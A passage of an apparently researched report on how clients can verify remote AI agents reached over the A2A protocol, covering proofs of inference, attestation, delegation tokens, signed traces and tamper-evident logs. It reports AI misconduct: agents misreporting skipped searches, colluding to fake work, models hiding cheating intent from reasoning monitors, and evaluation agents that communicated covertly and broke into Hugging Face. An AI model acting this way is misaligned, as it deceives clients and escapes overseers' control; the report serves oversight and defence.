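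Guo and colleagues avoid the need for an exact match. They calculate the scores that the committed model, running at full precision, would have given the possible next tokens if it had made the same token choices as the actual run. At each step, they measure the distance between these scores and those from the actual run. Rounding causes small distances, and a different model causes large ones. The provider proves that it calculated the distances correctly, and the auditor checks whether their distribution looks normal.

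They also save work by proving only a few answers. An auditor sends requests that look like those of ordinary customers and demands proofs afterwards. If the provider cheats on a share α of requests and one check detects a cheated answer with probability d, the number of audits needed to reduce the chance of escape to η is

N = log η / log(1 − αd)

N is about 3,000 if the provider cheats on 10% of requests, the detection rate is only 1% per cheated answer, and the chance of escaping detection is 5%. N doesn't grow with the volume of work, so the extra effort is negligible for a provider with billions of requests a day. Guo and colleagues measured a throughput loss of less than 1%.

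An importer that sends a few batches a month can't run 3,000 audits, but an auditor could run them for all the firm's clients. The method assumes that the provider can't tell the auditor's requests from real ones. Like the statistical tests, it would probably miss a provider that cheated on only one important request.

The proof also covers only the model's calculation, not the agent's whole task. The compliance agent might call its model 60 times and its sanctions database 120 times. For each proved model call, the importer would learn that the committed model produced the answer from the text it received, but not whether that text contained a genuine search result or whether the agent made a call for every supplier. If the compliance firm rents its model, the model company would have to supply the proofs.

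### What exists for A2A

No published A2A deployment or extension appears to use statistical model tests, hardware attestation or proofs of inference, though some companies may do so privately. The protocol wouldn't prevent it. The compliance firm could declare an extension in its agent card and attach a hardware report to each artifact:

```json
{
  "artifactId": "result-1",
  "name": "Screening result",
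  "parts": [ { "data": { "invoicesChecked": 200 } } ],
  "metadata": {
    "hardwareReport": "(signed report with measurement and nonce)",
    "artifactSignature": "(made with the key named in the report)"
  }
}
```

A2A has no standard format for such reports, so this one is invented. The firm could also put the measurement in its signed card, but the importer would still have to compare it with a hardware report and get the auditor's finding from the auditor.

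Some proposals come close to filling this gap. *InterSAGE* (2026) describes an agent protocol with mutual attestation, in which two agents prove their identities to each other by answering challenges with secret keys. An agent could still pass this check after its operator replaced its model. A June 2026 draft would combine records of an agent's actions with remote attestation, but it is an individual submission to the IETF that no working group has adopted.

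### What each method establishes

| Method | Model | System prompt | Code | External tool calls | Good conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical test against a trusted copy | A probable match or mismatch over many requests | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Repeated test against the agent's own past results | That something may have changed | The same, without showing what changed | The same | The same | Only performance on the test cases |
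| Hardware attestation | The exact version, if it runs inside the protected area and the measurement covers it | The exact text, if the measurement covers it | The version that the hardware loaded | Which calls the code can make, if someone has inspected it, but not whether the replies are true | Nothing by itself |
| Cryptographic proof of inference | That the committed model produced the proved answer, exactly or within rounding error | Only if the operator commits to the prompt as well | Only the calculation that the proof covers | Nothing, since the proof treats replies as given | Nothing |

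None of the methods shows that an agent behaves well, because approved code can do harm while running exactly as written. The model may have a fault that the auditor overlooked, or a hidden instruction in an invoice may cause it to clear a sanctioned supplier. The hardware report and the artifact's signature would still be valid. Millions of lines of ordinary code are hard to audit, and nobody can predict a model's every answer by reading its billions of weights. An auditor can limit the damage by checking that the surrounding code restricts the agent's access to data and network addresses, whatever the model outputs.

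Knowing the version makes tests of behaviour more useful. Suppose an auditor finds that one version of the compliance agent catches 95 of 100 difficult names. If a hardware report shows that the same version screened the importer's invoices, the importer has reason to expect similar performance on similar names. But the test gives it no evidence about kinds of names the auditor never tried.

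## When the delegate passes the task to other agents

A hardware report on the compliance agent doesn't cover other agents it brings in. Suppose 35 of the 200 invoices are in Russian or Arabic, and the compliance agent sends them over A2A to a third company's translation agent. The importer never chose that company and may not know it is involved.

A2A treats this sub-delegation as a separate task with a new identifier. The compliance agent is now the client and has its own login at the translation agent.

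| Party | What it learns through A2A | What A2A does not tell it |
|---|---|---|
| Importer | The compliance agent's card, messages and result | That a translation agent exists, who runs it and which invoices it received |
| Compliance agent | The importer's login, and the translation agent's card and output | Whether the translation agent used further agents |
| Translation agent | The compliance firm's login and the 35 invoices | Who made the original request, and whether that company agreed to the handover |

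The invoices name the importer as the buyer, so the translation firm can guess where the work comes from but can't verify it.

The importer also has no agreement with the translation firm. Tomašev and colleagues point out that in a chain of three parties, the agreements each end has with the middle party don't give the first party any rights against the third. They expect the middle agent to send the first party a summary of the third's work, such as a quality score of 0.87. Here the compliance agent would be summarizing the work of a supplier it chose itself.

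Stopping the work is harder too. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a supervising agent that shuts down while the agents it launched keep running unseen, and recommends passing the stop signal down to them. In A2A, the importer can ask only the compliance agent to cancel, because the importer doesn't have the translation task's identifier.

### Who is asking for credentials

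Besides the flaw in context identifiers, Lotfi and colleagues consider "multi-hop identity loss" the most severe finding. A2A messages have no field for the original requester, so each agent can verify only who logged in to it directly.

This matters most when an agent far down the chain needs a credential. Suppose the translation agent needs to open a document in the importer's archive. It pauses its task and reports that it needs authorization. The compliance agent pauses its own task for the same reason, and the request is passed up to the purchasing agent and then to an employee of the importer. To the employee, the purchasing agent appears to be the one that needs access to the archive. The request has no field to identify the agent that started it or the agents in between, and the service that issues the credential doesn't get this information either.

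A malicious compliance agent could keep the credential as it passes through and reuse it later. A2A has a rule on protecting credentials, but Lotfi and colleagues argue that nobody can enforce it along a chain because the protocol never identifies the agent the credential is meant for.

Even when every agent is honest, the employee's approval has no defined meaning. AGNTCY notes that A2A standardizes when an agent asks for authorization, but not what the approval permits, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. Under the specification's working draft, an agent also must not assume that a credential covers later messages on the same task.

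Lotfi and colleagues propose that each request carry a signed token with the original requester and the chain of agents. AGNTCY has published an illustrative token that would do this, though it doesn't issue such tokens yet. Adapted to the invoices, it might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "(service that signs the token)",
  "sub": "employee@importer.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "translation-agent",
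    "act": {
      "sub": "compliance-agent",
      "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent" }
    }
  },
  "cnf": { "jkt": "(fingerprint of the translation agent's key)" },
  "a2a": { "taskId": "task-902" },
  "authorization_details": [
    { "actions": ["read"],
      "locations": ["(address of the archive)"] }
  ]
}
```

The outer "sub" field names the person whose authority the agents are using, and the nested "act" fields list the agents, starting with the current one. The "cnf" field ties the token to the translation agent's key, so a compliance agent that kept a copy couldn't use it. Lotfi and colleagues tested the idea much as they had tested context ownership, this time in the modelling language TLA+. The signed chain closed the gap in their model.

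An importer wants to know whether an agent in the chain had permission to act, whether it passed the task on, and whether it did the work properly. Researchers have built several schemes for chains of agents. The signatures in these schemes can provide evidence about permission and handovers, but not about the quality of the work.

### Tokens that each agent can narrow but not widen

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) presents the Agent Identity Protocol, released in March 2026. Its token is a list of signed blocks. The importer signs the first block, which sets the limits for the whole chain: what agents may do, how much they may spend, how many times they may delegate and when the token expires. Each agent that delegates then adds a block naming the next agent, the permissions it passes on and the purpose.

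In simplified form, the token for the invoices might contain this:

```json
[
  { "type": "authority",
    "signedBy": "importer",
    "scope": ["read:invoices", "search:sanctions"],
    "budgetCents": 1000,
    "maxDepth": 2,
    "expires": "2026-11-20T15:00:00Z" },
  { "type": "delegation",
    "signedBy": "purchasing-agent",
    "delegate": "compliance-agent",
    "scope": ["read:invoices", "search:sanctions"],
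    "budgetCents": 1000,
    "context": "Screen 200 invoices" },
  { "type": "delegation",
    "signedBy": "compliance-agent",
    "delegate": "translation-agent",
    "scope": ["read:invoices"],
    "budgetCents": 200,
    "context": "Translate 35 invoices" }
]
```

An agent or tool that receives the token checks every signature, the expiry time, the number of delegations and whether each block stays within the limits of the one before it. If the compliance agent tried to give the translation agent a larger budget than its own, the check would fail. With "maxDepth" at 2, the translation agent can't delegate any further under this token. The importer could set "maxDepth" to 1 to prevent the compliance agent from delegating to the translation agent.

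In A2A, agents put their AIP identity in the agent card and the token in the task's metadata. The receiving agent can check permissions without contacting a central server, though it may need to fetch the public keys.

The budget caps each token separately, and the protocol doesn't add up what agents spend. The compliance agent could therefore exceed the importer's €10 limit by issuing ten tokens of €2 each. Prakash leaves tracking the total to the software that runs the agents.

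When the work ends, the agent that did it can append a completion block with the cost and a hash of the result. By default this is the agent's own claim, and even a bad translation can have a valid hash. AIP allows but doesn't require the delegating agent or an outside party to check the result and sign a statement about it.

Each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes to the token. A token with five delegations stays under 2.5 kilobytes and takes less than a millisecond to check. In a live test, one agent delegated to another, and both used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. AIP took 2.35 milliseconds out of about 2.75 seconds, or 0.086%. Prakash ran this test only ten times, on a single machine.

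AIP also rejected all 600 attempts in a security test that ran six kinds of attack 100 times each. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six kinds. They missed delegating too many times and leaving the purpose blank, which break rules that ordinary tokens don't have. The test therefore confirms that the software enforces AIP's rules, but it is weak evidence about attacks that those rules don't cover.

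AIP's evidence is strongest on permission, one of the three things the importer wants to know. AIP shows a handover only if the compliance agent adds a block for it to the token, and the importer sees that block only if it gets the finished token back. The token controls access only to services that check it. Once the translation agent has a copy of an invoice, the token can't stop the agent from forwarding it.

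Prakash relies on tokens expiring in less than an hour rather than on revoking them. A thief could still use a stolen token until it expires, unless the connection protects against this. A screening that outlasts its token would need a new one.

### Separating the current caller from inherited authority

When the translation agent receives a request, the compliance firm's login proves who sent it but not that the importer allowed it. A valid permission from the importer doesn't prove who is now presenting it. Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, built a prototype that checks the sender's identity and the permission separately.

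They simulated a medical reimbursement with four parties: a client that starts the request, a patient's agent, a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent. They then added security information to the A2A messages in three layers:

| Version of the prototype | Median local processing time | Size of the data sent |
|---|---|---|
| No added protection | 0.02 ms | 513 bytes |
| Adds signed details about the current caller | 1.09 ms | 996 bytes |
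| Adds proof of the authority inherited from earlier agents | 3.00 ms | 2,893 bytes |
| Adds a signature on each agent's request | 5.11 ms | 3,870 bytes |

These times exclude network time. The slowest 5% of runs with full protection took more than 13 milliseconds, which is still short compared with the seconds a language model may need.

The prototype rejected 14 of 15 attacks, which included posing as another sender, changing the text of a request, raising the authorized amount, adding an unexpected agent and resending an old message. Donno and colleagues repeated five of the attacks 100 times each, and the prototype rejected them every time. They note that these repetitions show that the prototype behaves consistently on fixed inputs, but don't measure how often it would detect attacks in general.

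The attack that got through wrongly gave the hospital's agent permission to approve the reimbursement. The prototype checked that the right agents appeared in the right order, but not that each agent's permissions fell within the previous agent's. AIP does check this. Donno and colleagues tested only the part of the software that checks the path, so an outsider couldn't have carried out this attack against the whole prototype.

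A separate test exposed a more serious weakness. The prototype protects the inherited authority with a code that depends on a secret key, and every agent that creates or checks the code has that key. The hospital's agent raised a limit from €120 to €9,000, recalculated the code and signed its request as usual, and the insurer's agent accepted the request. Any agent that can check such a code can also forge one. Prakash raises the same objection to macaroons, an older kind of token whose holders can narrow the authority it grants.

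Donno and colleagues suggest keeping the original party's signature along the chain, so that the compliance agent could check the importer's limits but not change them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns against treating another agent's output as proof of authorization, and recommends checking authorization again at every privileged action.

The prototype also assumes that everyone knows the four parties and their order in advance. The importer couldn't have supplied such a sequence, because it didn't know that the compliance agent would hire a translator. The prototype checks who may request a payment, but not whether the insurer's agent assesses the claim competently.

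### Rebuilding the path from a signed trace

Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026), in *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, propose a Verified Execution Trace, a chain of signed messages that an auditor can use after the task to rebuild the path. At step i, the agent Aᵢ creates this message and signs its hash:

mᵢ = (ID, tᵢ, i, D, Aᵢ, Aᵢ₊₁, C, R, P, H(mᵢ₋₁))

ID identifies the task, tᵢ is the time, and D is the deadline. Aᵢ₊₁ is the next agent, C is the work Aᵢ completed, and R is the work that remains. P lists the agents the user allows to take part, and H(mᵢ₋₁) is a hash of the previous message.

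The importer creates the opening message, which contains the request, deadline and list of agents. In the next message, the compliance agent hands the translation task to the translation agent. The translation agent adds the translated text and hands the rest back to the compliance agent, which completes the screening and returns the result. Each agent passes on all the earlier messages along with its own. If the compliance agent later deleted the original handover, the hash in the translation agent's message would no longer match.

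Each receiving agent checks that the sender and receiver are on the importer's list, that the deadline and list haven't changed, and that the message is neither late nor a repeat. It can verify either the latest signature or all of them. Laws and colleagues recommend verifying all of them, because the extra time is negligible compared with the time the model calls take.

After the task, an auditor repeats the checks on the whole chain and can also ask the agents for their copies. If an agent signed two different messages for the same step, those messages prove that it cheated. If a task stalls, the auditor blames both the last known sender and the agent that should have received the work, because it can't tell which of them dropped it.

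Valid signatures don't rule out false content, so a language model then reads the trace and names the agent it considers malicious. Laws and colleagues tested this with teams of four agents on problems that no agent could solve with only its own information. They made one randomly chosen agent malicious in each run and tried 13 kinds of attack.

The auditor's verdict included the guilty agent 98% of the time. Its precision was 83% because four of the attacks triggered a check that implicates two agents, a verdict the researchers count as half right. The model took 3.3 seconds per audit on average.

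In the attack closest to a dishonest translation, a malicious agent passes a false intermediate result to the next one. When the work reached the malicious agent, this attack spoiled 46% of the tasks that agents running gpt-6.1-sol otherwise solved, and 86% with the smaller Qwen3.8-27B. The auditor named the malicious agent in 83% of these cases, its lowest score for any attack.

The auditor's instructions state that exactly one agent is malicious, which an importer might not know, and require it to name one even if none obviously is. Laws and colleagues intend the audit for cases in which a user already suspects a problem. But if a bad result came from an honest mistake, the auditor would still name an agent as malicious, and the test doesn't measure how often that happens. Performance also depends on how the instructions are worded. On seven of the attacks, the model identified the right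 agent 96% of the time with the researchers' own instructions, but 64% of the time with instructions adapted from earlier work on finding ordinary mistakes.

The scheme also assumes that the user is honest, the auditor can be trusted, the public keys are correct and messages between honest agents always arrive. The list of allowed agents creates a practical problem for the importer, which would have to approve the translation agent before the compliance agent could use it openly. Laws and colleagues describe an extension for agents that work in parallel, but they tested chains in which one agent works at a time.

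The three schemes provide different evidence about the translation agent:

| Scheme | Permission to act | Passing the task on | Quality of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Identity Protocol | Strong evidence, within the limits in the token | Evidence of handovers that agents add to the token | Only the agent's own claim, unless someone checks the result |
| Donno and colleagues' prototype | Evidence against outsiders, but not against an agent that holds the shared key | A check against a path known in advance | None |
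| Verified Execution Trace | Evidence that the agent is on the user's list | Evidence of handovers that agents sign | A language model's judgement, separate from the signatures |

### Undeclared subcontractors and colluding agents

Suppose the compliance agent pastes the 35 invoices into a cheap translation website and presents the translations as its own work. None of the three schemes would detect this. The AIP token would contain no block for the website, and its delegation limit wouldn't help because the website doesn't require a token. In Donno and colleagues' prototype, the path would contain exactly the expected agents. The Verified Execution Trace would contain a valid message in which the compliance agent claims to have done the translations.

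As Laws and colleagues argue, a branch of the work can't affect the result if its output never reaches an honest agent or the user. But here the website's translations enter the result under the compliance agent's signature, and the website may also keep the invoices.

Keeping the invoices in an archive that requires a token wouldn't help, because the compliance agent could open them with its own token and copy the text to the website. Audited code running in protected hardware could prevent this by contacting only approved addresses.

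The translation agent would need the same restriction, and the importer would need proof of it. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) explains that in hardware attestation, one party usually checks one protected area. Even if the importer has checked the compliance agent and the compliance agent has checked the translation agent, the importer can't automatically trust the translation agent. That depends on what each report covers and whether the compliance agent has the authority to vouch for others. No existing hardware handles this for a whole chain.

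Colluding agents can defeat the schemes while following the protocol. The compliance and translation agents could agree to bill for a translation that nobody made. The translation agent would sign invented text, the compliance agent would accept it, and all the signatures would be valid. A language model might detect that the text makes no sense, but the auditor in Laws and colleagues' test could name only one of the two agents.

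The compliance and translation agents could also hide a third agent that handled the invoices between them. The compliance agent would sign a replacement message addressed directly to the translation agent, which would continue the chain from there. All the hashes would match, so the false path would look genuine unless the third agent showed the auditor the original message. Laws and colleagues exclude collusion from their guarantees. Prakash lists collusion within the granted permissions as something AIP doesn't prevent, though the record of who delegated to whom may help an investigator. In Donno and colleagues' prototype, a single agent with the shared key could falsify the path without colluding.

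Requiring both sides to sign each handover doesn't solve this, because colluding firms would both sign, but it does protect against stolen keys. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) considers a record in which only the receiving agent signs. A thief with the translation agent's key could then claim that the compliance firm had hired it. If the compliance firm must also sign, the thief needs that firm's consent or key as well.

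### What a full chain reveals

The compliance firm may have good reasons not to show the importer its chain. The AIP token above would reveal which translation firm the compliance firm uses and that it pays at most €2 of its €10 for the work. The importer could hire the translation firm directly and ask for a lower price. The translation firm would see the €10 limit and might ask for more.

The Verified Execution Trace reveals even more because each agent receives the complete history. The translation agent would get the importer's full request, any screening results so far, and the list of every agent the importer allows, which might include the compliance firm's competitors. Opaque execution normally hides this information from the translation agent.

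The record may also contain personal data about people who had no part in the task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that showing such a record to auditors or partners may break the privacy rules that the audit is meant to check.

Selective disclosure could reduce the conflict by letting the holder of a signed document prove one fact about it and keep the rest hidden. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) uses a signature scheme called BBS+ to do this. An agent can prove that its trust rating is above a threshold without revealing the rating or its place in the chain. It can also prove that it has a valid list of tools without showing the list. Creating the proof takes about 14.7 milliseconds. Checking it takes about 13.8 milliseconds, which is 142 times as long as checking an ordinary signature. These delays are hardly noticeable in a task that takes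 minutes.

With similar methods, the compliance firm might prove, without naming anyone, that an authorized person had approved the task. Proving that a whole chain followed the importer's rules would be harder. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* explains that a chain has several signers and several steps at which permissions shrink, and that many permissions don't reduce to a number that a proof can compare with a limit. The importer might also work out the hidden names by combining proofs from different steps. No standard yet covers how to join the proofs safely.

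*Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) proposes attaching such proofs to A2A messages and compares two ways to use them along a chain. Each agent can request and check a separate proof, which adds a delay at every handover but leaves a record of each one. Or one agent can combine the statements into a single proof for the next company to check. The compliance firm could use a combined proof to show the importer that every payment to its subcontractors stayed within a limit, but the importer would have no separate record of each handover.

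## Records of what a remote agent did

Suppose a bank blocks the importer's payment to Example Timber, a supplier the compliance agent cleared four months earlier. The importer wants to know whether the agent ever searched for that name. Whether the importer can find out depends on who kept records, what they wrote down and who may read them.

### Three kinds of record

The importer can keep its own log without anyone's permission. Its software has access to every message, state change and artifact that crosses the boundary, and to what the purchasing agent did with the result, such as approving a payment.

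The compliance firm's log can be much more detailed, with entries for each call to the language model, each search of the sanctions database, and each error, retry and handover to another agent. The firm decides how much of this to record and how long to keep it.

A shared trace joins the two. It consists of spans, which are timed records of single operations. Each span identifies the operation that started it. If both companies send their spans to the same place, someone can follow the job from the importer's request down to a single database search.

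| Event in the invoice example | Importer's log | Compliance firm's log | Shared trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| The importer sends 200 invoices | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent asks which lists apply | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent makes 120 database searches | No | If the firm records them | If the firm also exports them |
| Four searches return errors | No | If the firm records them | If the firm also exports them |
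| The translation agent receives 35 invoices | No | If the firm records it | If the firm also exports it |
| The translation agent does its work | No | Only what it sends back | If the translation firm exports its spans |
| The agent returns the artifact | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The importer pays a cleared supplier | Yes | No | If the importer exports it |

A client that has lost its log can recover part of it from the remote agent. Version 1.0 of A2A lets a client list its tasks, which the Agentic AI Foundation notes is useful if it has lost their identifiers. But the list leaves out artifacts unless the client asks for them, and the remote agent may have deleted old tasks by then, so it is safer to save every message and artifact on arrival.

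### How a trace identifier travels

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* leaves tracing and monitoring to established business practice. Its error-handling rules recommend that a remote agent log system errors, such as a lost database connection, but simply skipping a supplier would not count as a system error.

A2A's guidance for companies, in a version from June 2025, recommends that clients and remote agents take part in distributed tracing, keep detailed logs with task identifiers, and maintain audit trails of significant events, including actions that touch sensitive data. *Enterprise Implementation of A2A*, a version from March 2026, keeps the advice on tracing and logging. The guidance requires encrypted connections in production but only recommends these records. An operator could follow all of the recommendations without ever showing a client its logs.

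The guidance recommends a standard web header called `traceparent`. The purchasing agent's software might send this one with the invoices:

```
traceparent: 00-4a7c19e2b05d4f6e8a31c7d9025be6f4-7b21d0c4e95fa638-01
```

The first two digits give the version of the format. The long number identifies the whole trace, the next one identifies the purchasing agent's current span, and the last two digits show whether the sender may have recorded that span. The compliance agent puts the same trace number on its own spans and names the purchasing agent's span as their parent. When it hires the translation agent, it passes on the trace number along with its own span's identifier.

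Openlayer's *a2a protocol* explains that common tracing tools can add and read the header without any work by the developers, because A2A's software libraries run over ordinary web connections. Openlayer, which sells a monitoring service, joins the two agents' records into one trace when both agents export them to it.

The importer and the compliance firm would have to agree to share a trace store, because the trace header carries no records back. Aion's A2A tracing extension specifies that trace information travels only from the client to the remote agent and onwards, and that remote agents should not return it in their responses. Without a shared store, the importer can still quote the trace number when it asks the compliance firm about the job. That helps an honest firm find the right entries quickly, but it doesn't give the importer access to them.

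Another optional extension does send records back. Stephens, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *A2A Extensions*, describe a traceability extension whose central message, the ResponseTrace, lists the agent's steps. Each step is a call to a tool or to another agent. In simplified form and with invented field names, the compliance agent's trace might begin like this:

```json
{
  "steps": [
    { "toolInvocation": {
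        "tool": "search_sanctions_list",
        "company": "Example Timber",
        "list": "EU" } },
    { "agentInvocation": {
        "agent": "translation-agent",
        "trace": { "steps": [] } } }
  ]
}
```

If the translation agent also supports the extension, its steps can appear within the compliance agent's list. The importer could then count the searches and see that a translator was involved. This is close to what it would have seen over MCP, but the compliance agent writes the list itself and can omit a step or make one up. The firm also has to be willing to reveal its subcontractor.

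### Eon's provenance extension

A list of an agent's steps may still leave out what a reader needs to check its answer. Eon had this problem with Buzz, its assistant that passes questions to specialist agents. One specialist, the Eon agent, turns a question into a database query, runs it and returns a table or a short text, such as "tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week."

The person who asked might accept that number, but a colleague who sees it later can't check it without knowing which tables the query read, what the company counts as a successful task, and what day the week began. The sentence contains none of this, and a second query with a different definition could give another number that looks just as precise. In the account the Agentic AI Foundation published, Eon calls missing provenance the biggest gap it found in A2A.

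Eon filled the gap with an extension. Alongside the text, the remote agent sends a structured envelope called DataContext, which carries the answer's provenance. A compliance agent could do something similar for each supplier:

```json
{
  "supplier": "Example Timber",
  "provenance": {
    "list": "EU",
    "listDate": "2026-11-14",
    "searchedAs": ["Example Timber", "Exampel Timber"],
    "result": "no match"
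  }
}
```

These fields are invented, but they show why provenance is more useful when the reader can repeat the step. If the importer has the November 14 list, it can search for both spellings, compare the results, and rely on its own search rather than the agent's description. If the compliance agent searched a private watchlist, the importer can't repeat the search and has only the agent's description.

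The client and the agent both have to know about an A2A extension to use it. The agent declares the extension in its card under a web address that serves as the extension's name. The client switches the extension on by sending that address in the `A2A-Extensions` header. An agent can make an extension mandatory and return an error to clients that don't support it.

An extension's address need not lead to a definition, so a client can use the extension only if a developer has already written code for it. Eon can write that code because it builds both Buzz and the Eon agent. If a customer connected an agent with a different provenance format, Buzz would receive data it couldn't interpret. Eon therefore wants a registry where software can look up what an extension's address means. It also wants A2A to have a standard place for the identity of the person making the request.

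### The five properties of an auditable agent

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts from five things an auditor has to determine: what the agent did, in what context, whether it followed the rules, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. Each requires the record to have a particular property. The table applies these five properties to an importer that has only its own log.

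| Property | What the record must make possible | What the importer's own log provides |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Reconstructing each relevant action, with its inputs and outputs | The request and the result, but none of the 120 searches |
| Lifecycle coverage | Seeing the phases around those actions, such as retries, approvals and handovers | The agent's question about the lists, but no retries or handovers |
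| Policy checkability | Deciding mechanically whether the agent followed a stated rule | A verdict on rules about the importer's own messages |
| Responsibility attribution | Following an action back through everyone who caused it | The compliance agent, and no one behind it |
| Evidence integrity | Noticing later changes to the record | Protection for the importer's copy only |

Whether an auditor can check an agent's compliance with a rule depends on which details the log records. A check can find that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the record is insufficient to tell. Suppose the agent must search every supplier on both lists. The auditor needs to know the supplier and the list for every search. If the compliance firm's log records the supplier but not the list, the auditor can't determine whether the agent complied, even if all 120 entries look perfect. Nian and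 colleagues prove that a rule is undecidable if a required field is missing from every relevant entry, however many events the log holds.

None of these properties determines who may read the record. Even if the compliance agent's record had all five, an importer who couldn't read it would be unable to find out what happened to Example Timber. Auditability is therefore useful to a client only if the client, or someone it trusts, has access to the record.

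Nian and colleagues support their case with three sets of measurements. One is a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects, which produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. Almost two thirds concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. The scan did not measure whether the projects keep usable logs. The researchers argue that a project with such flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy records, which is plausible, but the evidence is indirect.

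The second set concerns Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs. Aegis allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to approve, then writes a signed record of the inputs, output, time and decision. These steps added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, or about one second over the compliance agent's 120 searches. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, a rate that would interrupt one or two of the 120 searches. Delay and false alarms are therefore poor reasons for a compliance firm to keep no log, although Aegis records only part of a chain of agents.

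The third set covers what an auditor can recover when the logs are gone. Each agent is built to leave a faint statistical pattern in its choice of words, which an auditor with the right keys can detect. In teams of four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the tokens to the right agent. With all the agents' identifiers removed, its score fell to between 22% and 24%, though rival methods scored at most about 4%. The importer could use this method only if the compliance and translation firms had both built the pattern into their agents beforehand. Even then, it might show which agent wrote a passage, but not whether any agent searched for Example Timber.

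All three sets rely on tools that members of the same group built, and nobody has yet used them together to audit one running system from start to finish.

### What a hash chain can and cannot prove

The fifth property, evidence integrity, matters most when the company that keeps the log might be at fault. Nian and colleagues rank protection in four levels: none, a log that only allows new entries, a hash-chained log, and a signed log.

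In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers both its own text and the hash of the entry before it:

hᵢ = H(eᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁)

Here eᵢ is the text of entry i, and H is the hash function. The compliance firm's log might contain these three entries, with invented hashes that are much shorter than real ones:

```json
[
  { "entry": 1,
    "event": "Received 200 invoices",
    "previous": "0000", "hash": "a41f" },
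  { "entry": 2,
    "event": "Example Timber, EU list: search timed out",
    "previous": "a41f", "hash": "c93b" },
  { "entry": 3,
    "event": "Returned result: 200 invoices checked",
    "previous": "c93b", "hash": "07d2" }
]
```

After the bank blocks the payment, the second entry is embarrassing for the firm. Suppose the firm changes "search timed out" to "no match". The entry's hash changes, say to 58e0, but the third entry still refers to c93b. Anyone who recalculates the hashes will notice the mismatch.

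The firm can get around this by recalculating the third entry's hash too. A computer can quickly rebuild even a chain of three million entries. The chain therefore helps detect changes by the firm only if someone else already holds its last hash. The compliance agent could send that hash, 07d2, with the artifact for the importer to store. Four months later, the rebuilt chain would end in a different hash, and the importer could prove that the log had changed.

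A signature alone doesn't solve this problem, because the firm has the signing key and can also sign the new version. But if the firm signs the hash it sends to the importer, it can't later claim that the importer made the hash up. The Verified Execution Trace chains messages between several companies in a similar way.

A hash cannot reveal an event that the firm never recorded. If the agent emailed Example Timber and the software wrote no entry, the hash chain would still verify. A hash also cannot reveal that an entry was false when it was written. The agent could skip the search, write "no match" and send the importer a valid hash.

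To catch that, the importer needs a record from someone else. If another company runs the sanctions database, its log should show a search for Example Timber at the time the compliance firm claims. Alternatively, audited code in protected hardware could log each search as it goes out, so the model can't skip an entry or invent one.

### Would the agent's reasoning settle it?

The importer could ask for the model's chain of thought, which OpenAI let METR read when METR examined cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol. The chain of thought might contain a line such as "the search timed out, but I will report all invoices as checked".

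But a model's written reasoning can omit what drove its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that an expert favours a certain answer. When the hint changed their answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models are now well over a year old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

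The reasoning of newer models is not necessarily easier to read. OpenAI found in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, was harder to monitor, meaning that a reader would have more trouble spotting misconduct in it. Such reasoning can still be faithful, in that it reflects what caused the answer. A model that writes very little, for example, could be hard to monitor without writing anything false. If the reasoning is either unfaithful or hard to monitor, the fact that it looks harmless gives the importer only weak evidence of a proper screening.

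Checking an agent's reasoning can also make it less informative. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues trained a model with a penalty for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. With a strong penalty, the model learned to keep cheating without writing down the intention. Compliance firms could unintentionally produce the same effect if they trained their agents to write reasoning that clients like to read.

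There are also practical obstacles. A compliance firm that rents its model may receive only a summary of the model's reasoning. The reasoning might also reveal the firm's method for matching names or what it has stored about other clients.

So the log of searches is better to ask for than the agent's reasoning. The importer can answer its question directly from the log, which reveals less about the method and which a second company can often confirm. The reasoning is most useful to an investigator who already has the log and wants to know why the agent reported a failed search as a success.

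### An investigation with inside access: Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report dates the attack to July 11–13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and on July 20 OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. Although OpenAI ran the agents itself, it took about a week to connect them to the attack.

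METR then ran a brief independent investigation and published its findings on August 26. The agents should have been isolated from one another. METR found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It also concluded that their main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation scored them.

METR could reach these conclusions because it had internal records, including evidence of the agents' reasoning and actions. Neither a task's final state nor an artifact would have shown that the board existed. The agents' supposed isolation was also a poor guide to what they had done, so an operator's statement that its agents can't communicate needs checking against records of what they sent.

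This was not an A2A deployment, and it was easier to investigate in one important respect, because a single company ran all the agents, held their records and let outsiders in. If the 1,200 agents had belonged to 50 companies, METR would have needed records and consent from each one. The company was also under unusual pressure to cooperate, because the victim was well known and the attack was already public. An importer with one blocked payment can't count on a compliance firm to open its files as fully.

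### Logs that only some people can open

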